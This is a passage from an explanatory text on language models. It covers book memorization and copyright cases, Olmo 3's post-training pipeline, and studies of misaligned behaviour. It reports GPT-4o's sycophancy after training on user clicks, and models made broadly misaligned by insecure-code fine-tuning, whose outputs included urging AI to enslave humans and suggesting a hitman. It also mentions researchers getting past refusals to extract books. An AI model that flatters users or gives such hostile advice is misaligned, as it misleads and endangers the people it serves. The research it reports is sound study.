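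The researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting only long, nearly exact passages. They recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied with the request. Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the figures aren't a ranking.

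The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less of the text. *Harry Potter* was again the exception. The team got almost the entire text of a copyrighted book only from Claude, and only for two titles. It had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so a random sample would presumably yield less. But it didn't try to extract as much as possible from each model, and a more persistent attempt might have recovered more.

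All four models are old by now, and the same figures may not apply to their successors. But the finding weakens the idea that post-training removes memorized text. When the court ruled on fair use in Bartz v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs had not alleged that the service ever gave a user a copy of their books. An author who could show that a service produces long passages from their book in response to simple requests would have a different case.

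### The Alignment Whack-a-Mole dispute

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can make commercial models reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of the text of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn detailed plot summaries into the corresponding passages of a novel. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 other books by 47 authors and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

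Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels made the models reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, in one case over 460 consecutive words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had much the same effect. The models reproduced far less after fine-tuning on machine-written stories. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores a model's ability to reproduce text it memorized in pretraining.

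The dispute is about their measure, which marks every word of a book that falls in a match of at least five words with any of the outputs, after removing five-word runs that also appear in the prompt. Cooper, who led the Llama study, considers it an invalid measure of memorization. A five-word match can easily be a coincidence, and adding up thousands of weak matches doesn't make them strong evidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no single output contained a match of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was based on.

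Cooper also objects that the prompts may reveal the answer. Suppose our pump manual reads "Close the inlet valve and drain the pump before removing the cover." In the prompt's summary, the mechanic closes the inlet valve, drains the pump and then removes the cover. A model that has never seen the manual could easily write "Close the inlet valve and drain the pump", which matches eight words in a row. The summary and the manual share no run of five words, so nothing is subtracted, and all eight words count as memorized.

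As a negative control, the team could have run its whole procedure on novels published after the models were trained and reported the coverage. This would measure how often this happens, since any score on those books would have to be a false alarm.

The team doesn't appear to have replied to Cooper directly, but the current version of the paper includes analyses that Cooper had found missing. One sorts the matched words by the length of the longest match that contains them:

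| Length of match | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

This largely supports Cooper's concern about short matches. Average coverage in the Murakami experiment was 48.5 per cent, but matches of 50 words or more covered less than 3 per cent of a typical book's text. Again there were exceptions, with some books having far more long matches than chance can explain. Matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o, and over 40 per cent of each of *The Hunger Games*, *Twilight* and *Sapiens* with at least one model.

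In the new version, the team also estimates a chance level by comparing outputs written for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1 per cent, well below the main results. Cooper had asked for a different control. A summary of one novel can't reveal the wording of another, so this comparison misses any matches caused by leakage, and the true rate of false alarms could be higher. In another check, the amount of overlap between a summary and its source barely predicted the longest match that a model produced. This suggests that the long matches didn't come from leakage, but Cooper hadn't claimed that they did. The check is only weak evidence about the five-word matches that make up most of the score.

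Cooper accepts that a model can't produce a 200-word exact match just by rearranging a summary in its prompt. So both sides can agree that fine-tuning brings out memorized text from some books. But the evidence doesn't support treating 85–90 per cent coverage as the share of a book that a user could obtain and read.

That matters for the legal use of the study, which Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) places among the efforts to supply the evidence of market harm that the judge in Kadrey v. Meta found missing. Liu and colleagues ask why anyone would pay for a text if a model can deliver it. Cooper answers that the experiments generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text, and estimates the cost for GPT-4o alone at over $11,000, or about $140 for each book tested. The buyer would get scattered fragments mixed with invented prose, and would need the original book to write the summaries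 and put the fragments in order, so the output is no substitute for a paperback. The long passages could still matter to a court if an ordinary writing tool produced them for users who hadn't asked for them.

### Are the weights a copy?

Copyright law has traditionally dealt with things such as books, discs and files, where a copy either exists or doesn't. But a model may produce a passage in one sample out of three, or one out of a thousand. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model has memorized a work, it is a copy of that work, just as a compressed file is a copy although nobody can read it directly. In their view, this is true even if nobody ever extracts the text.

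Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to be more practical and find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Under such a test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic.

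The consequences would be greatest for open-weight models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can argue that any stored copy is internal and that users get only new text, but publishing the weights gives the copy to everyone who downloads them. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, which could mean a million unlawful distributions of *Harry Potter* unless fair use protects them. The researchers see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly than closed ones.

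These results also create a problem for authors, because a claim about memorization would need separate evidence for each book and each model, which makes a class action much harder. In the Bartz settlement, hundreds of thousands of works could share one claim because Anthropic had downloaded them all in the same way.

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple prompts, and the Regional Court thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be chance. It concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though nobody can perceive the lyrics without running the model. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the exception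 for text and data mining. That exception covers the copies needed to assemble and analyse a corpus, but the court considered that retaining whole lyrics in a model went beyond analysis. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

In London, the stock-photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy even if it stored no pictures, because making it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible,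 such as a set of weights, could qualify. But she held that a model that had never contained a copy couldn't be an infringing copy, and found that Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Getty has permission to appeal on this issue.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court found that the model had memorized specific texts, while the English court found that the model it examined stored no images. Famous song lyrics are short and appear on countless websites, so they are among the easiest texts for a model to memorize. A typical stock photo is neither as compact nor as widely copied. Liu and colleagues argue that the London case might well have been decided differently with proof of stored copies. If so, training in a country with permissive rules would offer little protection, because a developer could infringe wherever it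 distributed the weights.

### What deleting a book could mean

If a model's weights can be a copy of a book, the copyright owner may want that copy removed. Retraining the model without the book is expensive and may not remove famous passages, because the model can still learn them from other people's quotations, as Phi 4 did. The cheaper option is unlearning, which trains the finished model further so that it no longer produces the text.

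It is hard to tell whether such a method has removed the text or only made it harder to reach. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model in the same family as the *Harry Potter* one. The base model's coverage was 92.0 per cent. After Meta's post-training, coverage on the same books was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, close to what the team found in models that refuse to recite. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. These figures use the disputed five-word measure, so short chance matches may inflate all of them. Even so, the large drop and recovery suggest that post-training had hidden much of the text without removing it.

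Meta's post-training wasn't designed to erase books, so a dedicated unlearning method might do better. But the tests by Rathi and Radford give little reason to expect a lasting deletion, since unlearning became easier to reverse as models grew. The largest models also memorize the most. Those tests targeted a whole subject. Removing one exact text may be easier, since the model can keep its knowledge of the plot and characters. For now, unlearning is better at changing what a model usually outputs than at guaranteeing that the text can't come back.

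How much this matters depends on which legal test prevails. If courts hold that a model contains a copy only when the text is easy to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect, making extraction difficult might be enough for a model on the developer's servers. If courts ask whether the text is still in the weights, as the Munich court did, suppressing it would not be enough. Suppression is also a weak remedy for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune the model again.

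An owner would have trouble checking the result under either test. With *Beloved*, a check using 50-token prompts would have missed most of what longer prompts revealed. Methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data without extracting it don't help much. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on models with public training data. Given one text from the corpus and a comparable text from outside it, the best methods picked out the corpus text about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The pump firm could pay for a test and still not know whether a model had trained on its manual. Even a perfect deletion would apply only to new copies of the weights, since Meta can't recall those already downloaded.

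## Olmo 3: turning a base model into an assistant

Post-training hid much of the book text stored in Llama 3.1 405B as a side effect. Developers use post-training mainly to turn a base model into an assistant.

A base model continues whatever text it gets. Given the prompt "What should I check first if the pump loses outlet pressure?", it might write more questions, because many web pages list such questions together, or a forum post from somebody with the same problem. An assistant would answer that the first thing to check is whether the inlet strainer is blocked. The base model may well have learned the same fact about strainers, but an answer is only one of several likely continuations of a question until post-training makes it by far the most likely one.

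Few developers publish the data they use for this. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published it for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and two main versions of each. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. The smaller Instruct model went through four rounds of post-training:

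| Round | One record contains | Records | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for reasoning | A prompt, reasoning and an answer | 2,268,468 | Mostly public prompts, with answers by other models |
| SFT for direct answers | A prompt and an answer | 2,152,112 | Public datasets and new examples of tool use, with most answers by models |
| Direct preference optimization | A prompt, a better answer and a worse one | 259,922 | Answers by strong and weak models |
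| Reinforcement learning | A task and a way to score answers | 171,950 | Public problem collections and chat prompts |

### Human answers and rankings in 2022

The order of these rounds goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote model answers to some 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning. For each of another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers that the model generated. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings and used its scores in reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

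Models now do most of the work that contractors once did. For Olmo 3, models wrote nearly all the answers, and the Olmo team used other models or simple rules to pick the better of two answers. People still supplied many of the prompts, including real users' requests to chatbots and exam questions written by subject experts. The team also chose between candidate versions of the model partly by trying them out, which it calls a "vibe test".

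### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the tokens of the answer. The largest part of Olmo 3's reasoning data is 752,997 mathematics examples. They contain far fewer distinct problems, because a problem can appear up to 16 times, each with a different worked solution. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote these solutions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the answers to chat and safety prompts.

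Unlike the K2-Horizon team with its synthetic pretraining text, the Olmo team checked much of this material. It ran generated programs against tests and kept only those that passed. If a prompt required an answer in exactly three paragraphs, a small program counted them. The team also removed answers that named another developer's model or contained many Chinese characters. A model trained on other models' answers can also learn to identify itself as one of them, so the team added 290 prompts about Olmo itself.

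To test the effect of each kind of data, the team fine-tuned an older Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples and then added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. Adding prompts with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4. The mathematics score stayed at about 74.5, but a programming score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Fine-tuning data can greatly improve the behaviour it demonstrates while making the model worse at something else.

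Instruct models that were first trained on the reasoning data scored 3.3 points higher on average than ones that weren't, and their answers were barely longer.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Once the model had been fine-tuned on reasoning, fine-tuning it on more good examples stopped helping. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks at that point. When the team fine-tuned it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, its average fell to 64.5. The team then paired each of those answers with one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the stronger model's answer. The average rose to 72.9.

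The method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). It dispenses with InstructGPT's separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs. For one pair, the Olmo team's version of the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ (1/|c|) × log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − (1/|r|) × log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

where

- x is the prompt, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one
- |c| and |r| are the lengths of the two answers in tokens
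- π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of answer c after prompt x, and π(r|x) is the same for r
- π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before DPO
- β sets how strongly a given change counts (the team used 5)
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the mechanic's question about lost pressure has a 20-token chosen answer explaining how to check the strainer and a 10-token rejected answer advising a new pump. The frozen copy gives them log probabilities of −24 and −9. When training starts, the model being trained is identical to the frozen copy, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

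After some training, the log probability of the chosen answer has risen to −22 and that of the rejected one has fallen to −10. Per token, the chosen answer has gained 2/20 = 0.1 and the rejected one has lost 1/10 = 0.1. The difference is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2, and multiplying it by β gives 1. Since σ(1) = 0.731, the loss is now 0.313.

The loss can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the two log probabilities had moved to −25 and −12, the chosen answer's would have fallen by 0.05 per token and the rejected answer's by 0.3. The difference of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.252, lower than before. DPO therefore rewards making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This helps explain why a model can learn from a pair when it doesn't learn from the better answer alone.

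Ettinger and colleagues found that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. For the Instruct model, they also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models and pick the best and worst. Their first attempt did no better than their older preference data, probably because nearly all the models in the pool were good. Results improved when they included answers from weak models in every set and always rejected the worst answer. Combining these pairs with the strong-and-weak pairs worked best, raising the average on nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 60.4.

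A model also learns whatever else separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. GPT-4.1 tended to choose longer answers, and large models write longer answers than small ones, so both kinds of pair taught the assistant to be wordy. For chat prompts, the team discarded pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the less wordy model did better after reinforcement learning.

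### Learning from tasks and checkers

In the last round, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating ones in the data, and a program scores its attempts. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A record might pair the question "How long does a pump that moves 40 litres a minute take to empty a 600-litre tank?" with only the number 15. The program accepts any attempt that ends with 15 minutes.

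For each task, Olmo 3 generates eight attempts. Suppose three are right and score 1, and five are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.375, so each right attempt is 0.625 above it and each wrong one is 0.375 below. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

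The checkers vary by task. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the stored one, accepting equivalent expressions. For code, a program runs the attempt against a set of tests, and for precise instructions, it checks each requirement. Open-ended chat has no such check, so the model Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1.

The 7-billion-weight Think model went through 1,400 steps of this training, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task. The resulting 716,800 attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, or more than seven billion tokens in total. Nobody had to write or buy this text, but the team estimates that generating it took about 14 times as much computing as adjusting the weights.

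The developer has to find suitable tasks but can reuse them. After the first release of the 32-billion-weight Think model, the team continued its reinforcement learning on the same tasks for another 21 days. The model's score on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score on IFBench, a harder test of precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. But it lost five points on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers.

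Tasks become too easy as a model improves. For the smaller Think model, the team removed every task that the model already solved in more than five of eight attempts. The next model will need harder tasks, and these are only useful if someone can reliably define what counts as solving them.

Models now write many of the tests as well. For several of the programming collections, GPT-4.1 rewrote each problem, wrote a solution and then wrote tests. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, and discarded the tests that the solution failed. This catches careless mistakes, but if GPT-4.1 misunderstood the problem, its solution could easily pass tests based on the same misunderstanding. In mathematics, checkers also give an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning the same score as a sound one.

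Training with a single kind of checker can also make a model worse at other tasks. When the team used only tasks with precise instructions, the model followed instructions better but its chat answers got worse. Adding chat tasks, which a judge model scored, largely prevented this.

### When users' approval becomes the reward

A developer whose product has hundreds of millions of users can also get scores for open-ended answers from the many users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI used these clicks in an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

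In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' clicks. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

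A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when they read it. Suppose a mechanic working on a leaking pump writes that the seal looks fine and the motor must be at fault. An answer that agrees may well get a thumbs-up because it is pleasant to read, and that rating won't reflect the pump leaking again a week later. If agreeable answers get more approval than correct ones, reinforcement learning makes agreement more probable, just as DPO made Olmo's answers longer.

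OpenAI changed several things in the same update and has not published separate tests of them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Its explanation is still plausible. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured whether users were pleased.

### Does post-training add anything new?

Many researchers think that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that post-training only brings it out. In 2023 the developers of LIMA, a model that became a decent assistant after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples, named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The proportions seem to support it. Olmo 3 7B processed 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 45 billion in post-training, or 132 to one. (The 45 billion covers only the fine-tuning on reasoning. Fine-tuning for direct answers added 3.4 billion.)

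Its scores after each round fit the hypothesis in part. These are for the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Tests | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| HumanEvalPlus | Short Python programs | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
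| IFEval | Precise instructions | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval | A judge model's preference | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA | Recall of single facts | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

General knowledge barely changed, and recall of single facts fell overall. The large gains were in mathematics, where the model has to apply what it knows. Researchers disagree about whether a model that improves this way has learned something new or only gained easier access to an ability it already had, and benchmark scores can't show which is true.

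*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. A program that does school mathematics from scratch would have to be very long. It can be much shorter if it may call on a pretrained model whose weights don't count toward its length, and the difference in length measures how much the model already contained.

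Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones. Some contained a prompt with a few examples, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained a small set of extra weights. With a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph of plain text, the pretrained Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without such help, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6 per cent.

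The researchers then compared Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training. The pretrained model needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, 67.6 per cent. A version with random weights never scored above 1.1 per cent with any program. After post-training, making the program longer than about one kilobyte barely improved the score, because the model was already close to its best. This suggests that post-training makes it easy to reach an ability that pretraining has already made available.

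This is the most careful support the hypothesis has had, but the post-training data included material for both tasks in the comparison, so the model had practised them, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. Also, no program the team tried got SmolLM3, another open model, above 58.4 per cent on GSM8K before post-training, whereas it reached 82.8 per cent afterwards. A better program might close that gap, but nobody has found one yet.

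Earlier critics had objected that fine-tuning scores keep rising as a developer adds examples, which shouldn't happen if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough to reach 72 per cent, while the last few points may need far more. The reply is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis, because the claim that post-training adds little then holds only up to a certain score.

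The measure also ignores how long a program runs. A chess program can start with only the rules and become very strong by playing millions of games against itself, even though the rules are short and don't contain that skill. Reinforcement learning resembles this more than fine-tuning does. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so if all 716,800 attempts by the Think model had received one, the verdicts would fit into 90 kilobytes. A small amount of information can therefore start a long search that finds something new.

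Ettinger and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They counted how many competition problems a model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This number should stay about the same if training only makes existing solutions more frequent, but it rose after DPO. It also rose when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Still, a base model might solve the same problems with thousands of attempts.

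Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training can make a model use its knowledge worse, whereas the hypothesis suggests that it should at worst leave knowledge unused. He asked six base models, including Olmo 3 7B, and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to answer the same question.

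The probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' own answers were often close to guessing or worse. Laubrock scored the answers on a scale where 0 means guessing and negative values mean the model tends toward the wrong answer. Post-training lowered the average score by 0.34. On newspaper articles, the Olmo 3 base model scored 0.60 before supervised fine-tuning for direct answers and −0.28 after it. In most cases where he could test each stage, the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages added little.

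Post-training had the opposite effect with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true from false in all the models, but several base models (not Olmo 3's) answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. Laubrock also fine-tuned an older Olmo model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The labels improved its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it judge short chat messages the wrong way round.

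The models are small, and others can repeat only part of the work because the German texts are confidential. The changes also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt. But given the results in both directions, "brings out" is too favorable a description of post-training. Post-training changes which of a model's many regularities determine its answer. This usually improves answers on the tasks in the training data, but can worsen them on tasks that nobody thought to include.

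### Rights in data made to order

A developer that commissions post-training data can settle ownership by contract, which is hardly possible with the millions of people and companies that own the works in a pretraining corpus. In the United States, an employer automatically owns the copyright in what its employees write for their jobs. The same applies to freelancers only if there is a signed agreement and the work is of certain kinds, such as compilations and tests. Companies therefore usually have annotators, the people who write and judge training examples, sign over whatever rights they have. Annotators are paid by the hour or the task and have no claim to a share if the data goes into a successful model.

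Their pay varies widely. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported in *TIME* that workers at the outsourcing company Sama earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text. OpenAI, which wanted the labels for a filter, paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade difficult tasks, said in 2025 that these specialists earned more than $85 an hour on average. As models take over routine answers, developers need fewer general annotators and more people who can write problems that the models get wrong.

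*Discit ergo est*, by Mahari and Longpre, argues that fair use is a weaker defence for somebody else who copies such a dataset than for somebody who copies books. They wrote it before the courts had ruled on any of the generative AI cases. People write novels and blog posts for readers, so a developer who trains on them uses them for a different purpose and takes few sales from them. A set of questions and model answers is made to train models, so a developer who copies it without permission uses it for its original purpose and avoids paying its maker.

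The later rulings mostly strengthen this argument. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases refused to count authors' lost training licences as harm. But developers are the ordinary customers for a dataset made for training, so a copy replaces a sale. Ross Intelligence lost partly because it had used Westlaw's headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did.

Licensing is also easier to arrange here, since there are far fewer datasets than web pages and their makers are usually known. Mahari and Longpre report that 23 per cent of the datasets made for supervised training in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit allowed only research or non-commercial use. They suggest that some makers would sell a commercial licence. The Olmo team left out data with non-commercial or unclear licences.

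However, copyright may cover less of such a dataset than its price suggests. A mark ranking answer A above answer B is hardly a piece of writing, and nobody can own the fact that a tank takes 15 minutes to empty. The maker may own the selection and arrangement, but that gives only thin protection. Many datasets also build on other people's text. SQuAD's more than 100,000 questions draw on 536 Wikipedia articles, and Mahari and Longpre point out that copying passages into a dataset changes them much less than training does.

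Model-written answers weaken the claim further, because American copyright requires a human author. If GPT-4.1 wrote the problem, the solution and the tests, copyright may protect little of that material, though the service's terms may still restrict how the answers are used.

Commercial developers therefore rely heavily on secrecy. Trade secret law can protect a collection of tasks and scoring rules even if no person wrote it. Annotators sign confidentiality agreements and often don't know which company's model they are working on. In September 2025 the data supplier Scale AI sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents with him.

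Secrecy doesn't protect against someone who produces the same thing independently. If the pump firm pays an experienced mechanic to write 500 repair problems with checkable answers, it can keep the file secret and sue anyone who steals it, but it can't stop a competitor from hiring another mechanic to write similar ones.

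## The insecure-code experiments: narrow fine-tuning data with broad effects

When the Olmo team fine-tuned a model on prompts with precise instructions, it got worse at programming. Early in 2025, a team from the Berkeley research group Truthful AI and several other institutions found a stranger side effect when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began giving hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The team named this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

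### Six thousand flawed answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The training set had 6,000 programming requests, none of which mentioned security. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that no comment pointed out. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies it and then gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

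After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks, as the team expected. The team then gave it eight open-ended prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team excluded incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

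The rate of bad answers was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for weaker models. The team chose the eight test questions because they leave room for bad answers, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary conversation would go wrong. When the team asked for answers as a Python string, which looks more like the training data, the rate rose in every model trained on the insecure code.

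### The same code, requested for a class

The team trained other models to find out which part of the data mattered. Training on secure answers to the same requests had no such effect, so fine-tuning on code in general wasn't the cause. Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't produce the broad hostility either. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safeguards.

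In the most informative comparison, the team kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The models learned to write the same code, but the broad effect largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intention an answer implies matters as well as its content. The same code suggests malice when the assistant hides the flaw from the user, but not when a teacher has asked for an example.

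The mathematics of training may explain how a few words in the request could make this difference. A model computes a score for every candidate token before it outputs one. Training raises the score of the next token in the example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the user has asked for a flaw, p might be 0.9 and the push 0.1, whereas without that request p might be 0.2 and the push 0.8, eight times as strong. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar explanation, that a request which makes the bad answer less surprising leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

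Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the class control with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1 per cent of answers on average were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent. In GPT-4.1, at least, the classroom request had confined the effect to prompts that resembled the training data.

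Answers that are harmless in themselves can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions in the same format as the sequences. Fine-tuning on numbers generated without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

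### A character learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general character that the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining corpus contains the words of swindlers, fictional villains and patient experts, and to predict them well, a model has to represent how each kind of speaker would continue. Making the villain more prominent lowers the fine-tuning loss because it makes sabotaged code more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to produce other things a villain would write.

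In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

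The team then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, to split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. It picked the 1,000 features that grew most after training on bad data and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity while it generates text. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally dubious characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects misalignment.

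Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Reasoning models became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded bad advice. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so this result fits the idea that training selected something already in the model. A few of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reported a second change. The feature that weakened most after training on bad advice is normally active at the start of every assistant answer. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models tested.

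Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the search to four open-weight models and to pretraining data. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models. The team then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the pretraining explanation, but it doesn't prove that a model trained without such documents would lack the features. Testing that would take a filtering experiment like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

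The term "character" is also a simplification. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it suggest illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad answers from any fine-tuned model.

### Rival explanations

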